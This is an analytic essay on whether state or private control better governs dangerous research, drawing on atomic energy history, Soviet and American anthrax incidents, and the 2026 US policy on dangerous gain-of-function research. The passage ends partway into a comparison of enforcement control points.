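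It is hard to tell how much the monopoly delayed civil nuclear power. A government reactor in Idaho produced the first nuclear electricity in 1951. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, a pamphlet on the agency's 28 years, also credits the agency's research with wide uses in medicine and industry. The Soviet Union opened a small nuclear power station in 1954 and Britain opened a larger one in 1956, while the first full-scale American station opened at the end of 1957. But the Soviet and British stations were also state projects, so their earlier opening dates do not support the case for private ownership.

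The years after 1954 suggest that the law had not been the main obstacle. By 1962, six sizeable power reactors had started up, only two of them without government subsidy. The boom came in 1966 and 1967, when electricity companies bought 51 reactors. General Electric and Westinghouse had stimulated that demand by selling complete plants at fixed prices, and together they lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. A government might not have accepted such losses to build a market, so private investment seems to have sped up the spread of reactors once the basic designs existed, though it also made the regulator's job much harder.

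### A promoter that was also the regulator

The 1954 Act made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* describes the aim as protecting the public without imposing excessive requirements that would hold the industry back. Walker shows what happened when the two tasks conflicted.

In January 1956, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with fast breeders than with ordinary reactors. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts concluded that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

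That June, with the application still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The next day Murray told the committee about the experts' doubts. The AEC offered the experts' report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress, only if the committee kept it confidential, and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before running the reactor. The reactor, later called Fermi 1, partially melted down in 1966 but did not release dangerous amounts of radiation.

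A more serious dispute began in late 1970, when researchers in Idaho started testing an emergency cooling system on a model of a reactor core. About 90 percent of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model was only nine inches long and differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that real cooling systems would fail, but they cast doubt on the calculations engineers used to predict what would happen in an accident. While it worked on new rules, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld information about them from the Joint Committee.

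The AEC had been short of evidence and staff. It had moved money from safety research on existing reactors to developing breeders. Between 1965 and 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while their caseload grew by about 600 percent. Walker thinks the agency considered the industry's growth a more immediate need than safety, though he does not accuse it of ignoring safety. In his view, its officials found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

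When news of the cooling tests spread, critics called for a halt to new licences, and public hearings went on until July 1973. President Ford signed the law abolishing the AEC on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that two new agencies took over the following January. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission became responsible for safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration for research.

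The conflict between the AEC's roles was only part of the reason for abolishing it. According to the committee report that recommended the bill to the U.S. Congress, the bill was also meant to bring together the government's scattered energy research, which the Arab oil embargo of 1973 had made urgent, as well as to "upgrade the regulation" of nuclear power.

The AEC's history suggests that public ownership does not remove the pressure to hurry. The commissioners owned no shares in Detroit Edison, but they had promised Congress a successful industry, and some members of the Joint Committee threatened to have the government build the reactors itself if companies were too slow. Splitting the agency separated safety decisions from that promise. A government that owned laboratories in another field could use the same remedy, provided that the safety agency could stop the work and did not answer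 to the people running it.

### Whether the monopoly protected the bomb

The 1946 Act had a mainly military purpose, and by that measure its record is mixed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about three years after the Act passed. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had thought the most likely date was mid-1953.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Fuchs began spying before Congress passed the Act, so his case is not evidence that its penalties failed, but it shows that a government can own every laboratory, guard the gates and read the scientists' mail, and still lose its most valuable secret. Fuchs acted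 from political conviction, and removing private investors would not remove that motive.

Secrecy also caused problems with allies. The 1946 Act barred any exchange of information with other countries on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards existed. The American proposal for such safeguards, the Baruch Plan, was never adopted. Britain, which had contributed scientists to the wartime project, was now shut out. It decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. British leaders had their own reasons for wanting a bomb and might have built one anyway, but the American law removed one reason to hold back.

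France first tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The weapons spread through the work of governments, sometimes with help from other governments, and their spread did not depend on American companies selling secrets.

The strongest evidence in the monopoly's favour is that no company or terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. It is uncertain how much the law contributed to this, because fissionable material is also scarce and very hard to produce. The American monopoly probably did more to stop private groups from getting bombs than to stop other countries.

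### Biopreparat

Government ownership went much further in the Soviet Union, where the state owned every laboratory and employed every scientist. It could ban private research without passing a special law.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme for decades afterwards (Medical Xpress, 2016). Much of the growth took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation set up soon after the signing. Officially it belonged to the civilian drug and microbiology industry, and it did produce vaccines and other medicines, but the military funded and directed its secret work. Ken Alibek, its deputy head before he moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that it had employed more than 30,000 people at its height.

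The civilian label gave Biopreparat a reason to buy equipment, recruit young biologists and build large plants, all of which a drug maker might need. Foreign governments had suspicions, but they learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British inspectors visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991, but Russia has never let them into its army's own biological laboratories.

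Biopreparat had no shareholders, but fear of the United States drove its work, and some Soviet officials refused to believe that the Americans had given up their biological weapons. In terms of the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, state ownership had removed the competing companies but left the enmity between the two governments.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected an accident at Compound 19, a microbiology centre in the city. The centre belonged to the army, not to Biopreparat.

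Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent years asking for permission to investigate the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States and presented the official account, that 96 people had fallen ill and 64 of them had died from eating infected meat. Several Americans who met them thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence. That year the Federation of American Scientists published Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* and asked the Soviet and American governments to open their biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists. The investigators reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union broke up.

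For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked without the hospital records, which local medical officials said the KGB, the Soviet security police, had confiscated. The team obtained a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, and compared it with gravestones, notes that pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies, and hospital lists. To find out where the victims had lived and worked, they interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and nine survivors or members of their families.

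The team then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven were in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

The team worked out the date from army reservists' classes and wind records. Five of the patients who lived and worked in other parts of the city were reservists who had attended classes at a base inside the strip that began on Monday 2 April. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the line of the strip for most of that day, but hardly ever during the rest of the month. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from Compound 19 on 2 April. Infected meat could not explain why the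 victims were in a line downwind of a military laboratory.

They counted 66 deaths and identified 11 survivors. Their death count differs slightly from the official list because they left out three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man. There may have been other survivors they could not trace.

The study provides strong evidence of where and when the release happened, but states that its cause was still unknown. *Matthew Meselson*, an article in The Scientist, states that the Soviet government caused the outbreak while developing biological weapons. That is probably true. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and was Russia's president by 1992, was quoted that year as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. Alibek later blamed workers who had failed to replace an air filter. But officers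 at the compound said they had been working on a vaccine and knew of no escape, and the 1994 study could not establish what they had been doing.

Because of the false explanation, the authorities warned people about uninspected meat and burned any they found at checkpoints on the roads into the city. Hospitals gave antibiotics, and about 80 percent of the 59,000 people eligible for a vaccine received at least one dose. But doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release. By then, several patients had died. If anyone at the compound knew on 2 April what had escaped, an immediate warning might have saved lives.

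### The anthrax letters of 2001

The American state had a different problem with anthrax. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two US senators. According to Medical Xpress, 22 people were infected and five died.

The FBI first concentrated on Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the army's main biological defence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He was innocent, and in 2008 the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. By then investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same laboratory who had helped them examine evidence from the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had carried out the attack alone and closed the case in 2010, but no court ever tested that conclusion.

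The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence in 2011 at the FBI's request. Its committee agreed that the letters contained a known laboratory strain of anthrax. The FBI had traced the material to a flask in Ivins's charge. The committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with that origin but did not prove it, and that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. It did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI replied that its case also relied on other evidence, such as his unusual hours in the laboratory.

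If the FBI was right, one of the government's own experts committed the deadliest biological attack in American history, using material he was authorised to handle. State control did not prevent this, because defence research requires some people to have access. Suppose 1,000 people in a country have access to dangerous agents, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deliberately misusing them in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 1 percent a year, or nearly 10 percent over a decade, whether they work for the army or a company.

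A monopoly lowers this risk only if it reduces the number of people with access or screens them better. After 2001, the American government tightened its screening, but it also spent far more on biological defence, so more laboratories and staff began handling dangerous agents.

### How secrecy hides accidents

An accident usually leads to safer work only if somebody outside the organisation hears of it, works out the cause and has the power to insist on changes. Secrecy can prevent any of these. In Sverdlovsk the KGB took the records, officials gave a false cause, and no newspaper or court could challenge them. The investigation took place thirteen years later, and was possible only because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

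Democracies as well as dictatorships have kept information about nuclear accidents from the public. In September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, and the authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people from their homes. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989. The CIA had learned of an accident there but did not make it public. In October 1957, a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. The British public knew about the fire, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report of the official inquiry because he feared it would endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States. The report was released thirty years later.

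In 1947 an AEC official ordered that any document about human experiments be kept secret if it might turn public opinion against the agency or lead to lawsuits. During the 1940s, doctors working for the atomic programme had injected hospital patients with plutonium. They did not tell most of the patients what it was, although protecting military secrets did not require hiding this from them.

Scientists inside the programme could object, but they risked their careers. In 1954 the AEC withdrew the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led Los Alamos during the war. It cited his character and associations with communists, but his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb was also part of the case against him, so other scientists could reasonably conclude that disagreement was dangerous. The government annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death.

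Companies also hide accidents, and may have strong financial reasons to, but a court can order a company to hand over its records and a regulator can search its premises. When the government runs the laboratory, it can classify the records and prosecute employees who leak them, so the people who would normally investigate need the government's permission.

This danger depends on how the state is organised. The AEC concealed information in 1956 and again in 1971, but Murray was free to tell Congress, the cooling tests reached the press, and Congress abolished the agency in 1974. Nobody in the Soviet Union could have exposed or abolished Biopreparat in this way. The faults in American state control took years to correct, but the worst faults of the Soviet system lasted until the state was collapsing.

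### The case for state custody

Still, a government can do things that a company cannot. It can post soldiers at a laboratory, investigate the lives of the staff and imprison someone who sells a secret. It can pay for guards and backup safety systems out of taxes, without having to recover the cost from customers. Under the 1946 Act, the AEC could inspect its contractors frequently and take back material from a careless user. A company that discovers a dangerous employee can usually do little more than dismiss him, and he may take what he knows to a competitor.

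A government that owns a programme can also end it quickly. President Nixon stopped the American biological weapons programme in 1969 by his own decision, without having to buy out investors or persuade companies to agree. Ending a profitable private industry would probably have taken years of lobbying and lawsuits. For people who think that some research should eventually stop, the ability to stop quickly may be the most important advantage of state ownership. But it only helps if the government wants to stop, and the Soviet leadership used the same power to expand its own biological weapons programme.

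The state has only a limited advantage in guarding materials. In 1965, American officials could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Some of them suspected that it had gone to Israel, but no investigation has proved a theft. In 1992, an engineer at a state nuclear institute near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time, and nobody noticed until police arrested him by chance. Effective security requires money and people who take guarding and inspections seriously, and Russia was running short of both then.

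Discipline can also work against safety. Thousands of Biopreparat's employees kept quiet about their work. That discipline would have been useful in a responsible weapons laboratory, but at Biopreparat it helped hide a treaty violation for years. A government that wants the benefits of discipline needs to give employees a way to report dangerous or illegal work to someone outside their chain of command.

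### Why there is no fair accident rate

These cases cannot show whether state or private laboratories have more accidents for the same amount of work, because historians know neither how many accidents the secret programmes had nor how much work they did. The Soviet Union might have had other releases that killed small numbers of people and that local doctors never recognised. Even a careful count of known accidents would therefore tend to make open programmes look more dangerous than secret ones.

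The work also differed, since governments made weapons, sometimes in large quantities, while most companies made medicines or electricity. A high accident rate in weapons plants might come from the work itself and have little to do with ownership. Moving a private vaccine laboratory into public ownership would not turn it into a weapons programme like Biopreparat.

Sometimes it is unclear whether to attribute an accident to the state or to a private company. In 2007, the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England, which a publicly funded research institute shared with Merial, a private vaccine company. Investigators thought the virus had probably leaked from faulty drains that both used. Merial had been growing the virus in much larger amounts, but the institute was responsible for the pipes, and there had been a long disagreement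 over who should pay to repair them. The American atomic plants raise the same difficulty, since Hanford was government property managed by General Electric.

Finally, the worst accidents are too rare to show whether state or private laboratories are safer. Suppose that state laboratories had one major release in 1,000 laboratory-years and private ones had none in 200. This would be weak evidence that private laboratories are safer, because even if both kinds had the same risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, there would be an 82 percent chance of no private release in 200 laboratory-years. Detecting a difference in risk would take thousands of laboratory-years of similar work, reported honestly by both.

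## Controlling biology through public funding and mandatory review

The American government controls dangerous biological research mainly by choosing what to fund. It has not taken over this research the way it took over atomic energy in 1946. Its main instrument is now the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026 and published on 28 July. The policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a biological agent new or stronger harmful properties, and for some research abroad. It applies to federal laboratories and to universities and companies that receive federal grants.

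The dispute behind these controls began in 2011, when Dutch and American teams each made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A 2012 policy required extra review for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding work that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in December 2017 and brought in a new review, which examined only a handful of projects. A broader policy followed in May 2024, with a starting date of 6 May 2025, according to the American Society for Microbiology (ASM). The day before that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more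 than fourteen months.

### What the ban covers

A project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening a useful immune response to it, or a vaccine's protection against it
- making it resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
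- making it hardier, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing the species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating an agent that is extinct or eradicated in nature

The project must also be one that "could result in significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The harm can also come from information, such as a published method that others could misuse.

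The ban's scope depends mainly on the test of harm to society, because the list of outcomes is so broad. A "biological agent" is any microorganism that can harm a living thing, and earlier policies applied to far fewer. Suppose a doctor wants to widen the range of bacteria that a virus kills, so that it can treat an infection that antibiotics no longer cure. Read literally, the list covers this project because it changes the species the agent can infect. The project falls outside the ban only because nobody would expect it to do society serious harm.

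The definition also takes usefulness into account. A footnote requires that a project's contribution to vaccines or other medical defences "be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences", though the policy gives no method for doing this. Under this rule, if two laboratories proposed the same change to the same virus, a reviewer might class one project as dangerous and the other as acceptable because it would help to test a vaccine.

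Another footnote brings mirror organisms under the ban by counting their creation as a way of making an agent more harmful. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use only one form in their proteins and one in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems might miss it because they recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away.

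Mirror life is a rare case of a government acting before the technology exists and before any company has a large stake in it. Acting this early makes it hard to mark where the forbidden work begins. Chemists already make mirror-image versions of small proteins, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the machine that builds proteins in cells, would make such molecules much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. The government's policy does not define a mirror organism, so the funding agencies will have to decide how close a project may come to making one.

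Purely computational work is exempt, even if it designs a new form of a biological agent, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government lists as "of concern". The rules apply once a researcher proposes to make what the computer designed. This boundary is workable because a laboratory has to order materials and grow something, whereas anyone can run software. But it fits poorly with the policy's premise that information can cause serious harm, since a working design for a dangerous virus would be such information. The White House science office is to set up a group to monitor the combination of biology and AI.

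### One proposal from attestation to decision

Suppose a virologist at a state university wants to know why a bird virus rarely infects mammals. She plans to grow altered versions of the virus in mammal cells, and one of those versions might infect mammals more easily than the original.

Before she applies for a grant, she must decide whether her project is dangerous gain-of-function research, potential dangerous gain-of-function research or neither, and confirm her answer in writing. "Potential" means that experts would expect one of the listed outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but very unlikely. She does not intend to make the virus more dangerous, but she cannot rule out doing so, so she declares the project potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

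Her declaration triggers a review by the university's review committee, which must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. She and the committee write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A designated university official then certifies that the application is truthful, and the university confirms that it has checked her classification. She must also name her main colleagues and any foreign partners.

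The funding agency also checks the project and can reclassify it if the university has misjudged it. If the agency is seriously considering the grant, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that it involves no dangerous gain-of-function research, and better locks and training alone are not enough. The virologist might propose to attach the bird virus's surface protein to a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. This would test whether the protein allows a virus to enter mammal cells, without creating a new germ that could spread.

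The agency passes the file to a single government-wide board. Its members include biologists, doctors, ethicists and specialists in security and law enforcement, and intelligence agencies may give it information. The board should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. In a declared emergency, or if the work is critical to national security, senior officials can ask for a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days. The funding agency still makes the final decision, according to CITI Program, which trains university staff in research rules.

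If the researcher gets the money, the university's committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. Suppose a cell culture then produces a version of the virus that grows far better in mammal cells than anyone expected. If the work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

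Several people can therefore stop this project. As in the earlier arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse, each added veto makes a dangerous project less likely to go ahead and a good one more likely to be blocked. But almost all the vetoes depend on the virologist's initial declaration. If she had written that her project fell into neither category, and the university and the agency had agreed, the board would never have reviewed it.

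### Audits and penalties

To deter false or careless "negative attestations", the statements that a project needs no special review, the board may randomly audit up to 25 percent of them each year. There is no minimum. At the maximum rate, a researcher who made one false statement would have a 75 percent chance of avoiding audit, and one who made four would have a 32 percent chance of avoiding audit on all four. If the board audited only 5 percent, the latter chance would rise to 81 percent. The NIH receives tens of thousands of applications a year, so auditing a quarter of them would be a very large job for a new board.

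The penalties are heavy enough to matter even if audits are rare. An agency can cancel existing grants and bar a researcher or institution from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. It may also treat one employee's violation as the institution's own. Each grant must state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term used in the False Claims Act. Under that act, the government can recover three times its loss from someone who obtained its money by deceit, and a private whistleblower can bring the case and keep a share.

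Losing federal biology money for five years would be a disaster for a large university, and limited assets would not protect it as they protect Shavell's judgment-proof company. So universities have good reason to watch their own laboratories. They also have good reason to refuse a borderline project, since approving it would bring in one grant but might lose the university all its federal biology grants if the government later disagreed.

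### Research without federal money

All of these penalties depend on the government having money to withhold. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, wrote in a newspaper article that "the entirety of the biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy covers much less than the entire enterprise, and according to its first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take further action by Congress.

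| Who pays, and where the work is done | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Federal money, in any laboratory | No dangerous gain-of-function research; board review for potential cases |
| Other money, at an institution that receives federal life sciences funds | The institution must identify both kinds of research and report them to its main funding agency once a year |
| Other money, at an institution without federal funds | Nothing, though the government "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight |

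An institution without federal funds that ignores this encouragement may find it harder to win grants or contracts later. This risk could influence a young biotechnology company that hopes to sell vaccines to the army, but it would not influence a wealthy individual with a laboratory or a company that expects to rely on private investment.

The situation in the middle row of the table has already occurred. In 2022, scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an older strain of the COVID-19 virus. The NIH asked why it had not been consulted, and the university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself and did not need the agency's approval. Under the 2026 policy, a university in the same position would have to assess the work against the new definitions and, if it fell within them, include it in an annual report. The agency could receive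 that report months after the experiment had ended, and would treat it as confidential business information where appropriate.

The result is close to the opposite of a state monopoly. The government has barred itself and its grant holders from the most dangerous work, including creating a mirror organism, but private funders may still support that work, subject to other laws. The policy therefore doesn't address the concerns of people who fear private investment in particular.

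A rule tied to federal funding probably covers most of the American work that has caused alarm so far. Industry pays for most American medical research, but drug companies rarely have a commercial reason to make a germ more dangerous, and the NIH helped to fund both of the bird flu teams whose work started the dispute. The rule will cover less if the tools become cheaper, or if scientists who lose their grants find private or foreign sponsors, which the ban gives them a reason to seek.

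### What has followed since July 2026

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gave mid-November as the date for putting the policy into effect. The policy text has several deadlines. Agencies have 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the national board and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions. The November deadline is the date in the press reports. Departments have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to adapt their own procedures and grant terms, and universities have the same period to appoint their committees.

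None of these deadlines had arrived by early October 2026. In the meantime, the controls on federally funded work are stricter than those the policy will eventually impose. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, keeps all projects flagged as potential dangerous gain-of-function research on hold until the guidance and the board are both in place. NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described them as paused in early September. NIH had told grant holders in the spring and summer of 2025 to identify such projects, so some may have been waiting well over a year for a review that might allow them.

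New proposals could wait longer, because a university must have its procedures in place before it can send a potential case to an agency. If the university takes until the January deadline to set them up and the board then uses its full 90 days, the answer will come in mid-April 2027 at the earliest.

The NIH has also proposed replacing its general laboratory safety rules, which date from the 1970s. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) compares them with the draft. The present rules cover work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. The draft would add natural germs that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions, and would require institutions to report any incident in the two highest classes of containment laboratory. Like the present rules, it would bind only institutions that the NIH supports. The public can comment until 19 October.

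There is less visible progress on controlling privately funded research. Executive Order 14292 gave officials 180 days, until the start of November 2025, to develop a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research without federal funding, and to propose legislation if they lacked the power to do so. More than eight months after that deadline, the July policy still described the subject as one for an interagency working group to explore.

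The main bill in Congress, Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, would not fill the gap either. It would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board with power to approve, pause or change federally funded projects. A Senate committee approved it by 11 votes to 2 on 30 July 2025, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*, and the House has a companion bill. An earlier version passed the same committee by 8 votes to 1 in the previous Congress but never reached a floor vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). The current bill was still pending on the Senate calendar in June 2026.

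Paul's board would be stronger than the one in the July policy, because its decisions would bind the agencies and a later president could not abolish it with a new policy. But according to PolicySoup's summary of the bill, *Risky Research Review Act*, the board would have authority only over federal funding. The Act would therefore place no new limits on a company that pays for its own experiments.

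### Rules that already bind private laboratories

Congress has shown that it can regulate dangerous biology regardless of who funds it. In 2002, after the anthrax letters, it passed a law that led to the select agent regulations. They cover several dozen germs and toxins, including the agents of anthrax, plague and Ebola. Any public or private laboratory that wants to keep one must register with the government and admit inspectors, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Keeping a listed agent without registration can be a crime. Some experiments need advance approval, including certain attempts to make a listed germ resistant to a useful drug. The July 2026 policy leaves these rules in force.

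These select agent rules apply to companies as well as universities, but they cover only listed agents. The list includes the bird flu strains most dangerous to poultry, but not seasonal flu or the natural COVID-19 virus. A private laboratory that made an unlisted virus more transmissible might not break the rules unless the altered virus itself matched a listed description. The government can add agents to the list, but it usually does so after someone has recognised the danger.

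It would be difficult to give the new policy's broad definition the legal force of the select agent rules, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not tell people clearly what it forbids. An agency can attach a fairly vague condition to a grant and settle doubtful cases by discussion, but the phrase "could result in significant negative societal consequences" might not survive in a criminal statute. A list of named agents is clear enough to enforce but does not cover anything new. A licence would avoid part of the problem, since scientists would ask first and the offence would be working without permission, but Congress would still have to define who needs one.

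Licensing also requires enough officials to do it. Perkel reports in *'Select agent' clearances delayed* that when the select agent rules were about to take full effect in November 2003, agencies had completed only about half of their inspections, and the ASM asked for a delay. The new national board could face a similar backlog when the paused projects reach it, even with no private research to review.

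### Whether the definitions are too broad

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) raised the main objection to the policy the day after it was published. ASM supports oversight of pathogen research, but argues that the policy's definitions are broad, its penalties are high, and its line between dangerous and potentially dangerous gain-of-function research is ambiguous. It expects the ban to stop work that the country needs to protect itself against future outbreaks. Allen Segal, a senior ASM official, told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training.

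Others fear that researchers will avoid the whole subject. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* she thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious diseases. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap in existing safeguards another committee would fill, and who would choose its members.

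HHS, the federal health department, replies that the policy preserves the development of vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who has long campaigned against these experiments, calls the ASM's complaint "nonsense" because most of the seven categories already appeared in the 2004 Fink report for the National Academies. He thinks the ASM lost its chance to shape the rules by defending its members' privileges for too long. He also welcomes the requirement that researchers classify their own work, since he thinks they understand it better than any official.

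His point about the categories is correct but does not answer the objection. The Fink report listed experiments that deserved discussion and review before anyone did them. The 2012 policy used nearly the same seven outcomes as the new one, but applied them to only 15 agents and also required just a review. Scientists can tolerate a vague definition if a review is the worst result. Under the new policy, the definitions cover every biological agent, and a scientist can lose a grant or a career over them.

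The text also supports the ASM's complaint about ambiguity. It sets no numerical threshold for "substantial risk", so an experiment with a 5 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible might or might not qualify. Projects classed as potential dangerous gain-of-function research can receive money after review, yet the definition of a risk mitigation plan excludes plans for carrying out "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Read literally, this would forbid the research that the review is meant to allow. The agencies can correct such faults in their guidance, and much of the dispute may depend on how they do it.

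The argument over wording reflects a disagreement about whether the forbidden experiments were ever useful. Their defenders say knowing which changes make a virus dangerous helps health officials watch for them in nature and helps companies prepare vaccines. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, replies that virologists have never predicted a pandemic, and that the one that followed the bird flu work came from a coronavirus. He adds that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before those experiments began. This last criticism is strong, and the new policy would address it by requiring a written assessment in advance. His argument about prediction is weaker, because one pandemic in fourteen years is very little evidence and a study can help with a vaccine without predicting when a virus will appear.

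Neither side has measured the ban's downsides or how much risk it would remove. The board must publish its recommendations every year, and these may provide some evidence by showing how many projects it rejects and how many it allows after changing the experiment. They will not include the proposals that scientists never write for fear of the penalties, or the experiments that move to a private funder.

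## What can be detected and enforced

Withholding grants doesn't stop dangerous research by people with their own money, so a government has to find out who is doing it and make them stop. The easiest place to look is a control point, which is a material, machine or service that the research needs and that few suppliers provide.

Besides a control point, officials need a way to see who uses it, such as inspections or sales records, and a penalty that matters to people who break the rules. They also need to know how quickly the control will weaken as the technology gets cheaper or substitutes appear. Enforcement can fail if any one of these is missing. The Russian institute that lost 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992 had a control point and laws against theft, but nobody there noticed that the uranium was disappearing.

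### When a penalty deters

The threat of punishment deters people who weigh risks against benefits if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by skipping a safety review, and officials catch one such violation in ten. To deter the company, the fine has to exceed $500 million. If the company has only $200 million, it is judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, because it can't pay a fine that large. Officials would then have to catch more than a quarter of violations and fine the company everything it has, or threaten its managers with prison.

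California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. An AI developer that gains more than that by hiding a safety problem has no financial reason to obey, even if it is sure to be caught, unless it also fears for its reputation.

The chance of detection is hard to estimate because nobody can count the violations that officials miss. In biology it is probably low. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes a "troubling reliance on chance encounters" to find unlicensed laboratories in the United States. In December 2022, a city inspector in Reedley, California, found one after noticing a garden hose coming out of a building that was supposed to be empty.

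Some people do not care about being punished, and for them the value of F is irrelevant. Officials can stop them only beforehand. Control points are useful here because a supplier that refuses a sale prevents the harm.

### Four technologies compared

| | Control point | Who can see its use | Penalty | How the control wears away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and the material itself | Guards and inspectors who measure the stock | Prison for thieves, sanctions for states | Slowly, unless enrichment becomes much easier |
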